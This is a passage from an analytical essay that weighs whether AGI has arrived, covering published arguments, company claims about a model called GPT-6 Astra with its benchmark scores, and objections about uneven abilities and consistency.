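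### The case that AGI has already arrived

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that current language models are already AGI. According to Johnson's account for the university, they require breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within each. They don't require perfection, mastery of every task or a humanlike design, since no person is perfect or can do everything.

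Chen and colleagues judge the evidence in three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and ordinary conversation. In March 2025, other researchers at their university found that people in a Turing test took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they picked the real person. The middle tier includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and Chen and colleagues think leading models meet this as well. They don't require the top tier, revolutionary scientific discovery, because few people achieve it.

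They respond to complaints about reliability by saying that people also have false memories and biases, and that nobody denies people are intelligent. They argue that business leaders who demand perfect reliability from AI are applying a commercial standard rather than a test of intelligence.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, puts the arrival of AGI even earlier, as Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate, because people could ask them to do an open-ended set of things. On this view, adding reliability to the definition of AGI confuses how general a system is with how good it is.

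The argument is consistent, but it sets a low bar for AGI. A system that attempts everything and usually fails would qualify, and agent A nearly does. Chen and colleagues avoid this by requiring depth, so their claim depends on how deep a system's abilities must be and how often it must show them. The fact that people make mistakes is a reason not to require perfection, but it doesn't show that models make mistakes at a similar rate. Reliable comparisons of human and model error rates exist for few tasks.

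Another objection is that the same behaviour might be weaker evidence of intelligence in a language model than in a person. The concept of intelligence comes from studying people, whose minds nobody fully understands, while engineers designed language models to predict text. This objection matters for claims about minds, but much less for claims about which work an agent can do.

### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

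The dispute moved from journals to company announcements in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither statement came with a definition, test or threshold.

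Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that the researcher Gary Marcus made the same complaint within hours. Marcus helped develop the ten-domain score but also uses a different standard. With Miles Brundage, he proposed ten very different tasks and said that completing at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Forrester objects that several of them look more like tests of superintelligence. The field can thus make the standard for general AI harder to meet while companies claim to have met it.

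AGI Society assessed Astra against tests that researchers had already proposed. In one of these, ARC-AGI-3, an agent explores unfamiliar environments and has to work out the goal without written instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that kept a record of Astra's reasoning between requests. It also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, warns that a perfect score wouldn't prove that a system is AGI.

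The 37-point gap between two versions of the same agent is another reason to score the model and its software together. Hendrycks and colleagues might call the extra software a contortion, since it supplies a kind of memory. But Astra can use its earlier reasoning with this software, and someone who deploys Astra can provide the same software. The result doesn't show that Astra can retain what it learns from one month to the next.

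Other scores are less even. Astra got 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests office workflows. These scores don't directly measure jaggedness because the benchmarks differ in difficulty, but they make it hard to argue from Astra's best result that it could run an office.

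Claims of generality can also combine the abilities of different systems. Within days of the AGI statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about equations for fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model produced it, and Astra then helped formalise and check it. AGI Society rightly distinguishes what a company's models can do together from what one of them can do. Without this distinction, a collection of narrow specialists could count as a general system even if no agent could choose the right specialist.

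### Why uneven systems might not qualify

The best argument for requiring an even profile is that some work needs several abilities at once. An assistant that runs a project for a month has to read, reason, remember decisions and notice changes. Excellent reading can't make up for forgetting the client's instructions. Fourati's strict average is based on this reasoning. The earlier example of a long job made the same point, since a specialist usually reaches a step it can't do.

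Results on paid work give this position some support. The best agent completed only about two in five freelance projects to a professional's standard, and no current model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. These results show whether whole jobs get done, so they reveal missing abilities that a list of separate tests might not.

But a requirement to have no serious weakness can be too strict. A person who is blind or has severe memory loss may still be highly intelligent. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Supporters of an even profile therefore need to explain which abilities are essential. Ten domains taken from human psychology are a reasonable starting point, but Morris and colleagues warn that such lists may miss useful abilities that people lack. A model that does well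 on cognitive tests also may not do well on practical tasks.

Some critics object more to how a system learns than to its unevenness. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to consume the entire internet, and should learn and reason better than a person while being more compact and having read far less. This is close to Chollet's objection, discussed earlier, but it sets a very high bar, since people don't have to learn better than other people to count as intelligent. Ben Goertzel, another early AGI researcher, thinks Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. Several definitions of AGI require only that a system do what a capable person can do, so his first complaint alone wouldn't exclude Astra under them.

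### Whether breadth is the right goal

Wang and Ji (2025), in *AGI as Second Being*, reject the assumption that a wider range of tasks brings a system closer to intelligence. If performance were all that mattered, they argue, a large enough lookup table of questions and answers would count as intelligent. They propose three conditions that a system must meet before its breadth means anything:

- It can create new categories or rules and explain why they organise experience better than the old ones.
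- It can reconcile conflicting ideas and give reasons for its conclusions.
- It keeps a continuous identity over time, so that it can explain why it has changed its mind.

Their example of the last condition is a student who says one day that the Earth is round and the next that it is flat. If the student can't explain the change, we doubt that they understood either answer. A student who moves from "round" to "slightly flattened at the poles" and explains why has understood more, though both students changed their answers.

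This makes consistency part of intelligence, not just something customers want. Wang and Ji say a system doesn't show understanding if it answers A today and B tomorrow under identical conditions without explanation. Repeated runs test something close to this. By their standard, an agent that solves a GAIA problem in one run and fails it in the next has a deeper problem than a low score. Their condition about identity over time also points to long-term memory storage, the ability on which GPT-5 scored zero. Wang and Ji reached it through philosophy, while Hendrycks and colleagues used psychological tests.

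The lookup table is a good objection to measuring breadth with a fixed list of questions. It is weaker against tests with new tasks, because a table can't contain answers to questions nobody anticipated. Wang and Ji's description of language models as statistical recombination is also open to dispute. Leading models can write correct proofs of olympiad problems, and such a proof gives coherent reasons, which is much of what Wang and Ji's condition about reasons requires. It doesn't show that the model keeps a stable identity or can explain its changes of mind. Testing that would require following one agent for weeks and repeating the same questions as its evidence changed.
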